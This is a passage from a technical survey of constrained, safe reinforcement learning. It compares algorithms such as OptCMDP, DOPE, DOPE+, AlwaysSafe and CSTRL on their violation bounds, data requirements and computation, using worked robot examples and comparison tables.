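Their proof that the final policy is nearly optimal needs further conditions on how the policy depends on its parameters.

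"Safe" here still means harmless on average, so a safe policy can produce individual harmful responses. The method also needs a great deal of human feedback. The number of judgments grows roughly as 1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷, where ε is the accuracy and n is the number of policy parameters. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256, and increasing n tenfold multiplies the second by 100,000.

The language-model test therefore trained only eight parameters, added to a model whose three billion existing parameters stayed fixed. Simulated evaluators based on the models of Dai and colleagues supplied the feedback. A full run of 300 rounds used about 157 million simulated judgments, far more than people could realistically provide.

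| | Log barrier | Primal-dual method of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies over the limit during training | 0% | 43.5% |
| Worst margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

In a separate test with six states, three actions and three limits, 66.6% to 68.9% of the primal-dual policies broke at least one limit, and none of the log-barrier policies did.

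The log barrier is most useful when policies can do harm during training. For a developer who tests in isolation and deploys only one policy, the primal-dual method may be the better choice. The primal-dual policies that met the limit averaged 2.86 for helpfulness, still higher than the log barrier's final 2.74. However, the developer would need a reliable way to identify one of them.

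## 2020 to 2026: learning when the dynamics are unknown

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them by counting what follows each action. But it has to act before the estimates are accurate, and when the constraint has little slack, a small error can make the linear program infeasible.

Efroni and colleagues solved this problem in 2020 by letting the program choose a model as well as a policy.

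### Planning for the most favourable plausible model

Their algorithm, OptCMDP, learns in *episodes*, which are runs of a fixed length H from the same starting state. In each episode it takes four steps:

1. It updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It puts a confidence interval around every estimate.
3. It searches all models inside the intervals, together with all policies, for the combination that predicts the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
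4. It runs the chosen policy for one episode and records what happens.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the margin around an estimated transition probability p̂ after n observations is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) + 1/n. For a failure with an estimated probability of 0.01, the margin is about 0.001 after 10,000 observations. A margin of 1/√n, which ignores p̂, would be 0.01, as large as the estimate. The algorithm keeps separate counts for each step of the episode because the dynamics may differ between steps.

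With high probability, all the intervals contain their true values. When they do, the true model is one of the candidates, so the program has a solution whose predicted reward is at least that of the best safe policy. If the chosen policy does worse than predicted, it must have visited state-action pairs with wide intervals, and the new data narrow them. This principle is called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*.

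The optimism also applies to safety, so early policies tend to exceed the limit. In the robot example with a limit of 1, the intervals might put the chance of a breakdown at 0.15 to 0.25 for fast running and 0.03 to 0.07 for slow running. The most favourable model uses 0.15 and 0.03, so the program's solution runs the robot fast 78% of the time. At the true values of 0.20 and 0.05, this policy has an expected cost of 1.31. With a hundred times as much data, the intervals are about ten times narrower and the cost falls to 1.03.

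### The extended linear program

If both the visit counts and the transition probabilities are unknown, flow conservation multiplies one unknown by another and is no longer linear. OptCMDP avoids this by using one variable for each possible transition:

z_h(s, a, s′) = x_h(s, a) · P_h(s′ | s, a).

This is the probability that, at step h, the system is in state s, takes action a and moves to s′. Summing over s′ gives back the visit count x_h(s, a). Let P̂ be the estimated transition probability and β its margin. The *extended linear program* is:

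maximize Σ r̂_h(s, a) z_h(s, a, s′)

subject to

- Σ_{a, s′} z_1(s, a, s′) = μ(s) for every state s
- Σ_{a, s′} z_h(s, a, s′) = Σ_{s′, a′} z_{h−1}(s′, a′, s) for every state s and every step h after the first
- Σ ĉ_h(s, a) z_h(s, a, s′) ≤ d
- (P̂ − β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y) ≤ z_h(s, a, s′) ≤ (P̂ + β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y) for every transition
- z_h(s, a, s′) ≥ 0 for every transition.

Here r̂ is the top of the reward's interval and ĉ is the bottom of the cost's interval. The two-sided inequality keeps the model inside its intervals, and it is linear because P̂ and β are known numbers. For example, if the robot makes 4 fast steps and the chance of a breakdown is between 0.15 and 0.25, the expected number of those steps that lead to the broken state must be between 0.6 and 1. Dividing each z by the total for its state-action pair gives the chosen model, and the policy comes from the visit counts as before.

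This makes the program much larger. With 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 100, the ordinary program has 40,000 variables. The extended one has up to 4 million, with two interval inequalities for each. It needs variables even for transitions that have never occurred, unless the designer knows they are impossible. If each action can lead to only five known states, 200,000 variables are enough.

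The algorithm also has to solve a new program before every episode. At one minute per solution, a million episodes would take nearly two years of computing.

### Returning to the smaller program

The OptCMDP-bonus variant plans with the estimated transition probabilities and needs only the ordinary linear program. To account for uncertainty, it adds a bonus to each state-action pair's reward and subtracts the same amount from its cost. The bonus is roughly the margin on the reward or cost plus H times the sum of the margins on the pair's transition probabilities.

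These bonuses can be very large. Suppose a pair has 100 equally likely successors and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. Each transition then has a margin of about 0.0011, so for H = 100 the bonus is about 11, even though the reward for one step is at most 1. Such bonuses can make a policy's predicted total cost far below zero, though its true cost cannot be negative. Dynamic programming can replace negative totals with zero at each step, but Efroni and colleagues did not find a way to do this in a linear program over visit counts. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

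In both variants, the upper bound on total violation grows as the square root of the number of episodes, plus a fixed term that is much larger for the bonus variant. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 100 and up to 100 successors per action, the fixed term is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for the bonus variant and 4 × 10⁸ for OptCMDP, ignoring constants and logarithms. One episode can exceed its limit by at most 100, so the bonus variant's bound is uninformative for at least the first 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The difference in actual violations may be much smaller than the difference in bounds.

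### Two measures of violation during learning

*Regret* is the total shortfall in reward over all training episodes, compared with always using the best policy that meets the limits. Safe learning needs a similar total for costs, and there are two ways to define it. If π_k is the policy in episode k, the *strong* measure adds up only the violations:

Σ_k max(0, J_cost(π_k) − d).

The *weak* measure lets cautious episodes cancel unsafe ones:

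Σ_k (J_cost(π_k) − d).

Suppose the factory robot runs fast throughout 52 of 100 episodes and slowly throughout the other 48, roughly as it did under the Lagrangian method. The cost limit is 1, and the expected cost is 1.53 for the fast policy and 0.43 for the slow one. The weak total is about 0.2, so by that measure the robot looks almost perfectly safe. The strong total is 27.6, and it keeps growing at the same rate as long as the robot keeps switching between the two policies. Reward also has a weak and a strong total, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one and so offset another episode's shortfall.

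Even the strong measure uses each policy's *expected* cost, so it ignores individual runs that exceed the limit.

OptCMDP and its bonus variant keep the strong totals for both reward and cost to at most roughly √K over K episodes. The bound follows from the confidence intervals, whose widths shrink roughly as 1/√k by episode k, since 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K. Halving the average violation per episode therefore takes four times as many episodes.

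Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that need less computation. Both adjust a multiplier that sets how heavily cost counts against reward. In each episode, one solves an optimistic planning problem without cost limits, while the other only evaluates its current policy and changes it slightly. Both have bounds that grow as √K, but only for the weak measures. They concluded that linear programming gave the stronger guarantee. They believed the difference reflected how multiplier methods converge, not a weakness in their proof, and asked whether such a method could ever achieve a strong bound.

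### Learning without restarts

Singh and colleagues studied learning in one unbroken run, without resets to a starting state, under limits on average costs. They showed why optimism about reward alone is not enough. In their example, one of two states gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. Suppose that, from the other state, one action reaches the costly state with probability 0.75 and a second action does so with probability 0.5, and that the system leaves the costly state with probability 0.5 at each step. A learner that ignores the limit settles on the first action and spends 60% of its time in the costly state. If the limit is 55%, the learner violates it forever, although the second action would meet it.

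Their algorithm, like OptCMDP, requires the chosen policy to meet the limits in the chosen model. Over T steps, the expected shortfall in reward and the expected excess of each cost grow as T^(2/3), so halving the average excess takes eight times as many steps. Low costs can cancel high ones in this measure. The proof assumes that every stationary policy settles into a single recurring set of states. A designer can also choose a smaller excess on the most important costs by accepting weaker bounds on the reward and the other costs.

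### Strong guarantees without a linear program

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave the first strong regret bound for a method that adjusts multipliers, but the algorithm required a lot of computation. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues proved a strong bound for an efficient primal-dual method. They damped its oscillations by regularizing both the policy and the multipliers. In each episode, the algorithm only has to evaluate its current policy for the reward and each cost.

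The strong totals grow as K^0.93, so the average violation shrinks, but very slowly. According to the bound, halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues tested the method on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The unregularized method kept violating its limit, and changing the step size affected the frequency of its oscillations but not their size. The regularized method settled down, but with the settings from the theorem the benefit took many episodes to appear, so the reported results use settings chosen by experiment.

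A strong bound limits how many episodes can be seriously unsafe. If the total violation is at most R, at most R/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With a slightly tighter limit, the same argument shows that most policies satisfy the original limit with no violation. Müller and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee this for every episode without further assumptions, because a learner that knows nothing about an action must try it to find out whether it is safe.

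Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced the growth to √K, the same as for linear programming. Their multiplier is zero if an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the limit, and (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where H is the horizon and ρ is the Slater constant. At the higher value, the penalty for violating the limit outweighs any extra reward. The policy is updated by an algorithm designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes, so the multiplier's jumps do not invalidate the proof.

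The designer has to supply ρ, whereas OptCMDP only requires that some policy meets the limits. The bound also grows faster with episode length H. If the dynamics can differ at every step, it grows as H⁴, compared with H² for OptCMDP, and at 20 steps these terms differ by a factor of 400.

| Algorithm | Main computation in each episode | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? | Growth of total violation |
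|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Extended linear program | No | √K |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Ordinary linear program | No | √K, with a larger fixed term |
| Dual method of Efroni and colleagues | Planning without cost limits | Yes | √K |
| Primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues | Evaluating one policy | Yes | √K |
| Müller and colleagues | Evaluating one policy | No | K^0.93 |
| Stradi and colleagues | Evaluating and adjusting one policy | No | √K |

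### How much data a safe final policy needs

A designer who trains in a simulator may care only about the final policy. The learner then needs enough data to come within ε of the best safe reward with high probability. How much data that takes depends on whether the policy may exceed its limit by up to ε or not at all.

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, answered this for linear programming when small violations are acceptable. They assume a *generative model*, a simulator that can start from any state-action pair on request. Their algorithm samples every pair equally often, builds intervals and solves the extended program once. For N cost limits and an error probability of δ, it needs

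(256/ε²) · S²AH³ · ln(12(N + 2)SAH/δ)

sampled transitions. The number of limits appears only inside the logarithm, so adding more limits requires little extra data.

The factor S² arises because Bellman's principle fails under a shared limit. Without cost limits, the Bellman equations identify the best policy, and proofs that use them show that an amount of data proportional to S is enough. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues could not use these equations, so they required accurate predictions for all policies at once.

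In 2022, Sharan Vaswani, Lin Yang and Csaba Szepesvári used a primal-dual method to remove the extra factor of S for discounted problems with one limit. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos extended the analysis to N limits in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025). Their bound on the amount of data needed is proportional to N if small violations are acceptable and to N³ if they are not, so going from one limit to ten multiplies it by 10 or 1,000.

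Real systems rarely allow a learner to start from an arbitrary state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) proved matching results in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* for a learner that collects its data in ordinary episodes.

| Work | Unit of data | Violations up to ε | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | Sampled transitions | S²AH³/ε² | Not covered |
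| Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári | Sampled transitions | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Buckley and colleagues | Sampled transitions | N·SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | N³·SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Liu and colleagues | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

The table omits constants and logarithms, and ζ is the Slater constant. In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, where each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1, an accuracy of ε = 1 is 5% of the largest possible total. With ζ = 1, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give about 3.2 million episodes if small violations are acceptable and 1.28 billion if they are not. At one step per second, these would take about two years and 800 years, respectively.

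Strict safety needs more data because the learner has to leave a safety margin. Suppose it tightens the limit by Δ and estimates costs to within Δ. It can meet the tighter limit by using the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise, which gives up at most HΔ/ζ in reward. To keep this loss within ε/2, Δ can be at most ζε/(2H), or 0.025 in the example. Replacing ε with this value of Δ in SAH³/ε² gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which is the strict rate apart from the constant, so halving ζ quadruples the data.

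In the formula of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, the constant and the logarithm together multiply the rate by about 3,800 for one limit and δ = 0.1. Their theorem also covers only accuracies finer than about 0.1 for a problem of this size, and reaching that accuracy would take about 10¹⁴ sampled transitions.

Liu and colleagues note that their rates match known lower bounds, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem of a given size. When small violations are acceptable, the lower bound is the same as for problems without cost limits, so in the worst case a cost limit barely increases the data needed. For strict safety, they rely on a lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for generative models, which also applies to learning in episodes because a generative model can simulate episodes.

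### One policy or a mixture

Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjust a penalty on cost within the estimated model instead of solving a linear program for the constrained problem. They do this because, in their analysis, a policy computed directly from the estimated constraint depends on the estimation errors at every step, which makes the bound worse. They also re-estimate a transition distribution only after its number of observations has doubled. Their approach saves data but not computation. In the example, the theorem requires about 160,000 rounds of planning for one version of the model when small violations are acceptable, and about 64 million for strict safety, again ignoring constants. For strict safety, the designer also has to supply ζ.

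The result is a random mixture of all the policies from training. "No violation" means that the mixture's average cost is within the limit, so some of the policies may exceed it. The extended linear program of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues produces a single policy, to which its guarantee applies directly.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the last policy of a regularized primal-dual method. For tabular problems, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε⁶, down from 1/ε¹⁴ in the analysis by Müller and colleagues. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000 times as many, whereas a guarantee for a mixture of policies takes only four times as many.

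The method also works with chosen features in place of a table, and the amount of data needed then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. This requires strict feasibility and features that can represent the differences in value between actions. Tran and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic problem, where its last policy was stable and the unregularized method oscillated more.

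### Re-solving the program for easier problems

The rates above are for the hardest problem of each size, and many problems are easier. Jiang and Ye measure how hard a particular problem is by the gap Δ between the best corner of the linear program's feasible set and the corners that are not optimal. For the factory robot with a limit of 1, the feasible set has only two corners. The best policy earns 71.6 and always running slowly earns 57.4, so a learner can tell them apart with little data.

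The algorithm uses a generative model and has two stages. The first identifies one optimal corner by finding which visit counts are positive and which limits the policy fully uses. For the robot, all three counts are positive and the limit is fully used. The second stage solves only the linear equations for that corner, and solves them again as new samples arrive. Each time, it adjusts the cost budget for what earlier solutions have used. If early solutions went over budget, later ones get a smaller budget, so the errors partly cancel when the algorithm averages the solutions to get the final policy.

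The data this method needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error ε takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much. Jiang and Ye also extend the result to runs of fixed length and to learning from ordinary interaction or a fixed set of past data.

The new bound grows much faster with the number of states. For problems without cost limits, it is of order S⁴A/((1 − γ)⁴Δε), compared with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for the best worst-case methods. Ignoring logarithms, the new bound is lower only if ε is below (1 − γ)Δ/S³. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.95 and Δ = 0.1, ε must be below 5 × 10⁻⁹, for total rewards of up to 20. Jiang and Ye attribute the extra factors to the size of the linear program. With cost limits, the bound also depends on how sensitive the program's equations are to small errors in their coefficients.

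## 2021 to 2026: avoiding violations while learning

OptCMDP exceeds its limit early in training because it plans with the most favourable values in its confidence intervals. A *pessimistic* learner plans with the least favourable ones. The table compares the two for the robot with a limit of 1 and the same intervals as before (0.15 to 0.25 for fast running and 0.03 to 0.07 for slow running).

| Breakdown chances used for planning | Chance of running fast | True cost | True reward |
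|---|---|---|---|
| Low ends | 0.78 | 1.31 | 79.3 |
| True values | 0.49 | 1.00 | 71.6 |
| High ends | 0.30 | 0.78 | 66.2 |
| High ends, with 100 times as much data | 0.47 | 0.98 | 71.0 |

Pessimism keeps the robot within its limit but reduces its reward somewhat, and this loss shrinks as data accumulate. A worse problem at the start of training is that the program has no solution if the high end for slow running is above 0.123, because even a robot that always runs slowly then appears to exceed the limit. With the interval formula from the first section, the robot needs about 430 slow steps to bring the high end below 0.123, and it can take them safely only if someone already knows that running slowly is safe.

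Once the robot has learned that slow running breaks it at most 7% of the time, it can start to experiment. It can run fast 6% of the time without knowing anything about fast running, because its expected cost would stay within the limit even if every fast step broke it.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this idea into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. Earlier work had achieved something similar only for known dynamics. The designer supplies a policy whose expected cost c₀ is known and lies below the limit d. Before each episode of H steps, the algorithm does the following:

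1. It estimates the dynamics, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes. A state-action pair with n visits at a given step gets the margin β = √(Z/n), where Z is a logarithmic factor.
2. It raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β, where S is the number of states, and each estimated reward by a larger multiple of β.
3. It computes the safe policy's expected cost with the raised costs. If the result is at least halfway from c₀ to d, it runs the safe policy for this episode.
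4. Otherwise, it solves the ordinary linear program with the raised rewards and costs and runs the resulting policy.

The factor 1 + HS accounts for two kinds of error. The cost estimate may be off by β. Each of the S transition probabilities may also be off by β, which can shift the estimated future cost by up to Hβ.

The reward bonus is larger because the best policy may fail the pessimistic cost test. The learner could then settle for a mediocre policy that passes and never collect the data needed to show that the better one meets the constraints. A large bonus for rarely tried actions steers the learner toward them whenever the raised cost estimates permit.

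These corrections are very large for all but tiny problems. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the correction still adds about 12 to the cost of a state-action pair that the learner has tried a million times, although the true cost of a step is at most 1.

### DOPE and its refinement

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept running the safe policy for very long stretches, which the formulas explain. One of the paper's test problems has three states, six steps and a limit of 3. Suppose the safe policy has a cost of 0.6, δ is 0.1 and the designer plans a million episodes. Even if every estimate is exact, the rule in step 3 keeps the safe policy in use for at least 210,000 episodes.

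DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) makes two changes. Its margins depend on the estimated probability, as in OptCMDP, so an unlikely successor state adds little to the cost. It also chooses the most favourable plausible model along with the policy, which requires the extended linear program.

DOPE can choose a favourable model without violating the cost limit because it adds a margin to the costs. The true expected cost can exceed the cost in the chosen model by at most this margin, so a policy that meets the limit with the margin included also meets it in reality.

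*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduced the added penalty further. DOPE assumes that every error in a transition probability could change the future cost by as much as H. These worst cases cannot all happen in one episode, because an episode's total cost is at most H. The variance of that total, which is the sum of the variances contributed by each step, is therefore at most about H², whereas bounding each step separately gives H³. The new algorithm, DOPE+, uses the smaller bound to replace a factor of 2H in the main part of the penalty with 8√H. The new factor is smaller only for episodes longer than 16 steps, and the new penalty has some extra terms.

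Yu and colleagues also found a small gap in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the penalty never grow as data arrive, but DOPE's penalty can grow. A slightly larger penalty closes the gap.

The table compares the three algorithms. In it, m = d − c₀ is the safe policy's margin, A is the number of actions and K is the number of episodes. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and it also leaves out regret terms that do not grow with K. The example has 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 10.

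| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Bound on episodes with the safe policy | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | (H³/m) · √(S³AK) | H⁴S³A / min(m, m²) | 64 billion |
| DOPE | (H³/m) · √(S²AK) | H⁴S²A / m² | 64 million |
| DOPE+ | (H^2.5/m) · √(S²AK) | H³S²A / m² | 3.2 million |

At one step per second, 3.2 million episodes take about two years. The omitted regret terms also matter, because the fixed term for DOPE+ is of order H⁵S³A/m², or about 10¹¹ in the example. Regret is at most 20 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first six billion episodes.

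Even without cost limits, every algorithm has regret that grows at least as fast as H^1.5 · √(SAK) on some problem. If the margin is a fixed fraction of H, DOPE+ matches this rate except for a factor of √S.

### What "zero violation" means

All three algorithms guarantee that, with high probability over the training data, the expected cost of *every* episode's policy is within the limit. This is stronger than the guarantees in the previous section, which allow some unsafe episodes. The probability covers all of training at once and is at least 1 − δ for OptPess-LP, 1 − 5δ for DOPE and 1 − 14δ for DOPE+, so 90% confidence requires δ to be 0.1, 0.02 and about 0.007, respectively. The theorems put no limit on the harm if the data turn out to be misleading.

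The guarantee applies to expected costs, so a single run can still exceed the limit by chance. In a million training runs with the factory robot's best policy, at least 15,000 would exceed the limit, and the total violation would still be zero.

### Where the safe policy comes from

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a self-driving car could start with a rule-based controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits. Many machines have something similar, such as a slow mode. But a cautious design isn't enough for the theorems, which require the designer to know before training starts that the policy's expected cost is below the limit.

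The exact cost is easier to obtain. Li and colleagues run the safe policy repeatedly until its measured margin is three times the statistical error. The number of episodes this takes grows as (H/m)², where H is the number of steps per episode and m is the margin. With 20 steps, one cost limit and a million planned episodes, 90% confidence takes about 560 episodes if the margin is 10 and about 56,000 if it is 1.

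A small margin is a much bigger problem later on. Reducing it from 10 to 1 multiplies DOPE+'s bound on the number of episodes that use the safe policy by 100, from two years to two centuries, and multiplies the main regret term by 10. In the robot example, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.6 cuts the safe policy's margin from 0.57 to 0.17. A robot that knows nothing about fast running can then run fast only 0.1% of the time instead of 6%, so it learns about fast running almost 60 times more slowly. With no margin, it could never try an action that might be worse than those it knows.

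If no one knows a safe policy, some violations during training are unavoidable, but they need not continue. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs only the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, not the policy itself. It tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, so each episode requires only dynamic programming. The total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total.

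Li and colleagues assume only that a strictly safe policy exists. Their method first learns such a policy, and all violations happen during this phase. The length of the phase grows as H⁴S²A divided by the square of the largest margin that any policy can achieve. For the example in the table, with a largest margin of 10, that is about 64 million episodes, all of which may be unsafe. "Constant violation" means that the total stops growing, though it may already be large.

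### Knowing only the part of the model that matters for safety

Designers often understand a machine's dangers better than its tasks. The risk of a robot arm's motor overheating, for example, depends on how often the motor has run recently, not on where the arm should put a part. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses such knowledge of the dangers in place of a safe starting policy.

They group states that are equivalent for safety. Two states may share a group only if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each group. If the model describes states by features, the designer can start with the features that affect the cost directly, add those that influence them, and repeat until none are left to add. States that agree on all these features form a group. If 5 of 20 yes-or-no features matter, about a million states form 32 groups, but if all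 20 matter, grouping does not reduce the number of states.

The method is sound only if the designer knows the exact costs, starting probabilities and transition probabilities *between groups*. The rewards and the rest of the dynamics can be unknown. A linear program for the groups alone would then be small and could find a policy with the lowest possible expected cost. That policy would also serve as a safe starting policy for DOPE.

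The program in "AlwaysSafe" is larger, because the learner also has to learn to earn reward. The program keeps all the variables of the extended linear program and adds visit counts for the groups. The cost limit and the known group dynamics apply to these counts. The abstraction therefore makes the learner safer without shrinking the program.

Each solution gives two policies. The *abstract* policy treats all states in a group alike. It is safe from the first episode, because its expected cost depends only on the known group model. The *detailed* policy can treat states in the same group differently, so it can earn more reward, but it may be unsafe while the learner is uncertain about the dynamics.

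One of the paper's test problems shows the difference. The controller moves to state X with probability 0.9 and to state Y otherwise, and the two states form one group. A risky action has a cost of 1 in either state. It earns a reward of 1 in X, while in Y an action with zero cost earns that reward. The expected cost may not exceed 0.1.

| Policy | Risky action in X | Risky action in Y | Expected cost | Expected reward |
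|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best abstract | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| Best detailed | 0.111 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Detailed, planned with the interval 0.8 to 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.213 |

In the last row, the learner's estimate of 0.9 is exactly right, but the policy is still unsafe because the program can use the more favorable value of 0.8 instead.

"AlwaysSafe" therefore tests the detailed policy before using it. Another linear program computes the policy's highest expected cost over all plausible models, and the learner uses the abstract policy instead if that cost exceeds the limit. The detailed policy may never pass the simplest version of this test, because the best policy often uses the whole limit and even slight uncertainty then pushes the worst case above it. A better version lowers the limit used for planning until the detailed policy passes. Simão and colleagues prove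 that both versions are safe in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, but they do not prove a bound on regret.

### Experiments with at most 24 states

Simão et al. and Bura et al. compared their algorithms with OptCMDP, while Yu et al. compared DOPE+ only with DOPE, all on tiny problems.

| Tests by | Problem | States | Steps per episode | Exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simão and colleagues | Three states in a ring | 3 | 6 | OptCMDP |
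| Simão and colleagues | The problem with X and Y | 6 | 2 | Detailed policy without the test |
| Simão and colleagues | Walking near a cliff | 24 | 15 | OptCMDP |
| Bura and colleagues | Three states in a ring | 3 | 6 | OptCMDP |
| Bura and colleagues | Buffer for streaming video | 21 | 10 | OptCMDP |
| Bura and colleagues | Stock in a warehouse | 7 | 7 | OptCMDP |
| Yu and colleagues | Three states in a ring, modified | 3 | 30 | None |

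Simão and colleagues averaged their results over 100 runs, with 100 episodes per run for the ring and 5,000 for the cliff. OptCMDP exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes on the cliff, while AlwaysSafe never did. But every feature of the cliff problem matters for safety, so AlwaysSafe was given the complete dynamics in advance and only had to learn the rewards. In the two smaller problems, only the version that lowers its planning limit both stayed safe and reached the best reward.

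Bura and colleagues repeated each test 20 times. In the streaming problem, the controller tries to keep the buffer from running empty and may use a fast connection for five of the ten steps on average. DOPE, OptPess-LP and "AlwaysSafe" all had zero violation, though "AlwaysSafe" could run only on the ring. DOPE had the lowest regret. In the tests of "AlwaysSafe", regret kept growing at a steady rate. Bura and colleagues say that comparing average costs can hide this growth, since even a small shortfall adds up if it never disappears.

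The safe starting policies in these tests came from solving the true problem with a much tighter limit, which a real learner could not do because it doesn't know the true dynamics. Bura and colleagues also tried starting policies with different margins, and the choice affected regret only moderately.

Yu and colleagues ran DOPE and DOPE+ for 200,000 episodes with five random seeds. Neither exceeded the limit, and DOPE+ had lower regret. But with the constants in their theorem, the penalty for this problem would still be above 100,000 per step after 200,000 visits, and no policy could pass the cost test. The tested version presumably used smaller constants, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover these results.

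Even these problems need fairly large programs. The streaming problem has 21 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, so its extended program has up to 8,820 variables. DOPE solves a new program for each episode after the initial phase.

### Several objectives at once

Li and colleagues extended zero violation to learners with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. They look for a *safe Pareto optimal* policy, meaning no other safe policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A safe policy that only unsafe ones can beat also qualifies, so deleting the unsafe policies from the unconstrained Pareto set misses such policies.

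The designer gives each objective a weight. A policy's shortfall on an objective is the gap between the value it achieves and the best value any safe policy can achieve. The algorithm, CSTRL, approximately minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. The best values are unknown, so CSTRL learns a separate policy for each objective alongside the main one. With three objectives, every round of training takes four runs.

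CSTRL updates each policy by changing its visit counts. It first increases the counts of transitions from state-action pairs with high estimated reward, which usually breaks flow conservation and may break the cost limit. It then *projects* the result, replacing it with the closest set of counts in KL divergence that is consistent with some plausible model and meets the cost limit.

This projection does not make the policy safe, because it uses the low ends of the cost intervals. Safety comes from a lottery at the start of each run. CSTRL computes an upper bound U on the new policy's expected cost, and if U is above the limit d, it runs the known safe policy instead with probability

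(U − d) / (U − c₀).

For example, if the limit is 10, the safe policy has a cost of 5 and U is 12, the safe policy runs with probability 2/7. The average cost is then at most 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 12 = 10.

Li and colleagues state that every executed policy is safe, but this is true only if the random draw counts as part of the policy. In the other 5/7 of cases, the learner runs a policy whose expected cost may be 12. In the first run, with 20 steps and the same limit, CSTRL acts completely at random with probability 1/3, even though this could incur a cost as high as 20. OptPess-LP and DOPE make no such draw, and each policy they run meets the limit by itself.

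Like the earlier programs, CSTRL requires a lot of computation. Each projection has a variable for every possible transition at every step, as in the extended linear program, but its objective is nonlinear. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is up to 800,000 variables, and three objectives require four projections per round. The bound on the final policy's shortfall falls as 1/√T over T rounds, but its main term grows with the inverse square of the safe policy's margin. Halving the margin therefore quadruples that term, but only doubles the main regret term for DOPE.

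A second version, PF-CSTRL, explores once without any preference weights and can then compute a safe policy for any weights from the same data. Both versions return a single policy by averaging visit counts, which preserves safety because the counts of safe policies form a convex set. However, the average as written uses each policy's counts under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A practical version would have to estimate these counts or pick one of the executed policies at random. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

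## 2025 and 2026: shields computed without linear programming

OptPess-LP, DOPE and "AlwaysSafe" keep every training policy within its limit by repeatedly solving linear programs as data arrive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of such methods to linear programming, and in 2025 they proposed a *shield*, a component that restricts an agent's choices to safe ones both in training and in use. They compute the shield once, with a form of value iteration, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train with it. To their knowledge, theirs is the first method to guarantee a limit on the failure probability throughout learning without linear programming.

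### Earlier shields

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) had come close. In its example, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor moves at random. The robot knows the dynamics but learns the cost of each movement only by making it. Before learning starts, the method picks a set of allowed actions for every state, so that any policy using only these actions keeps the failure probability within the limit.

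Choosing the sets is difficult because actions can conflict. In one of the paper's small models, the controller chooses *a* or *b* in one state and *c* or *d* in another, and the limit on the failure probability is 0.3. Only the combination of *a* and *c* exceeds it, at 0.36. A fixed list of allowed actions must forbid *a* or *c*, although each is safe without the other. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states. The method therefore finds one safe list, learns the best policy within it, and repeats this with other lists until the policy is good enough or provably optimal.

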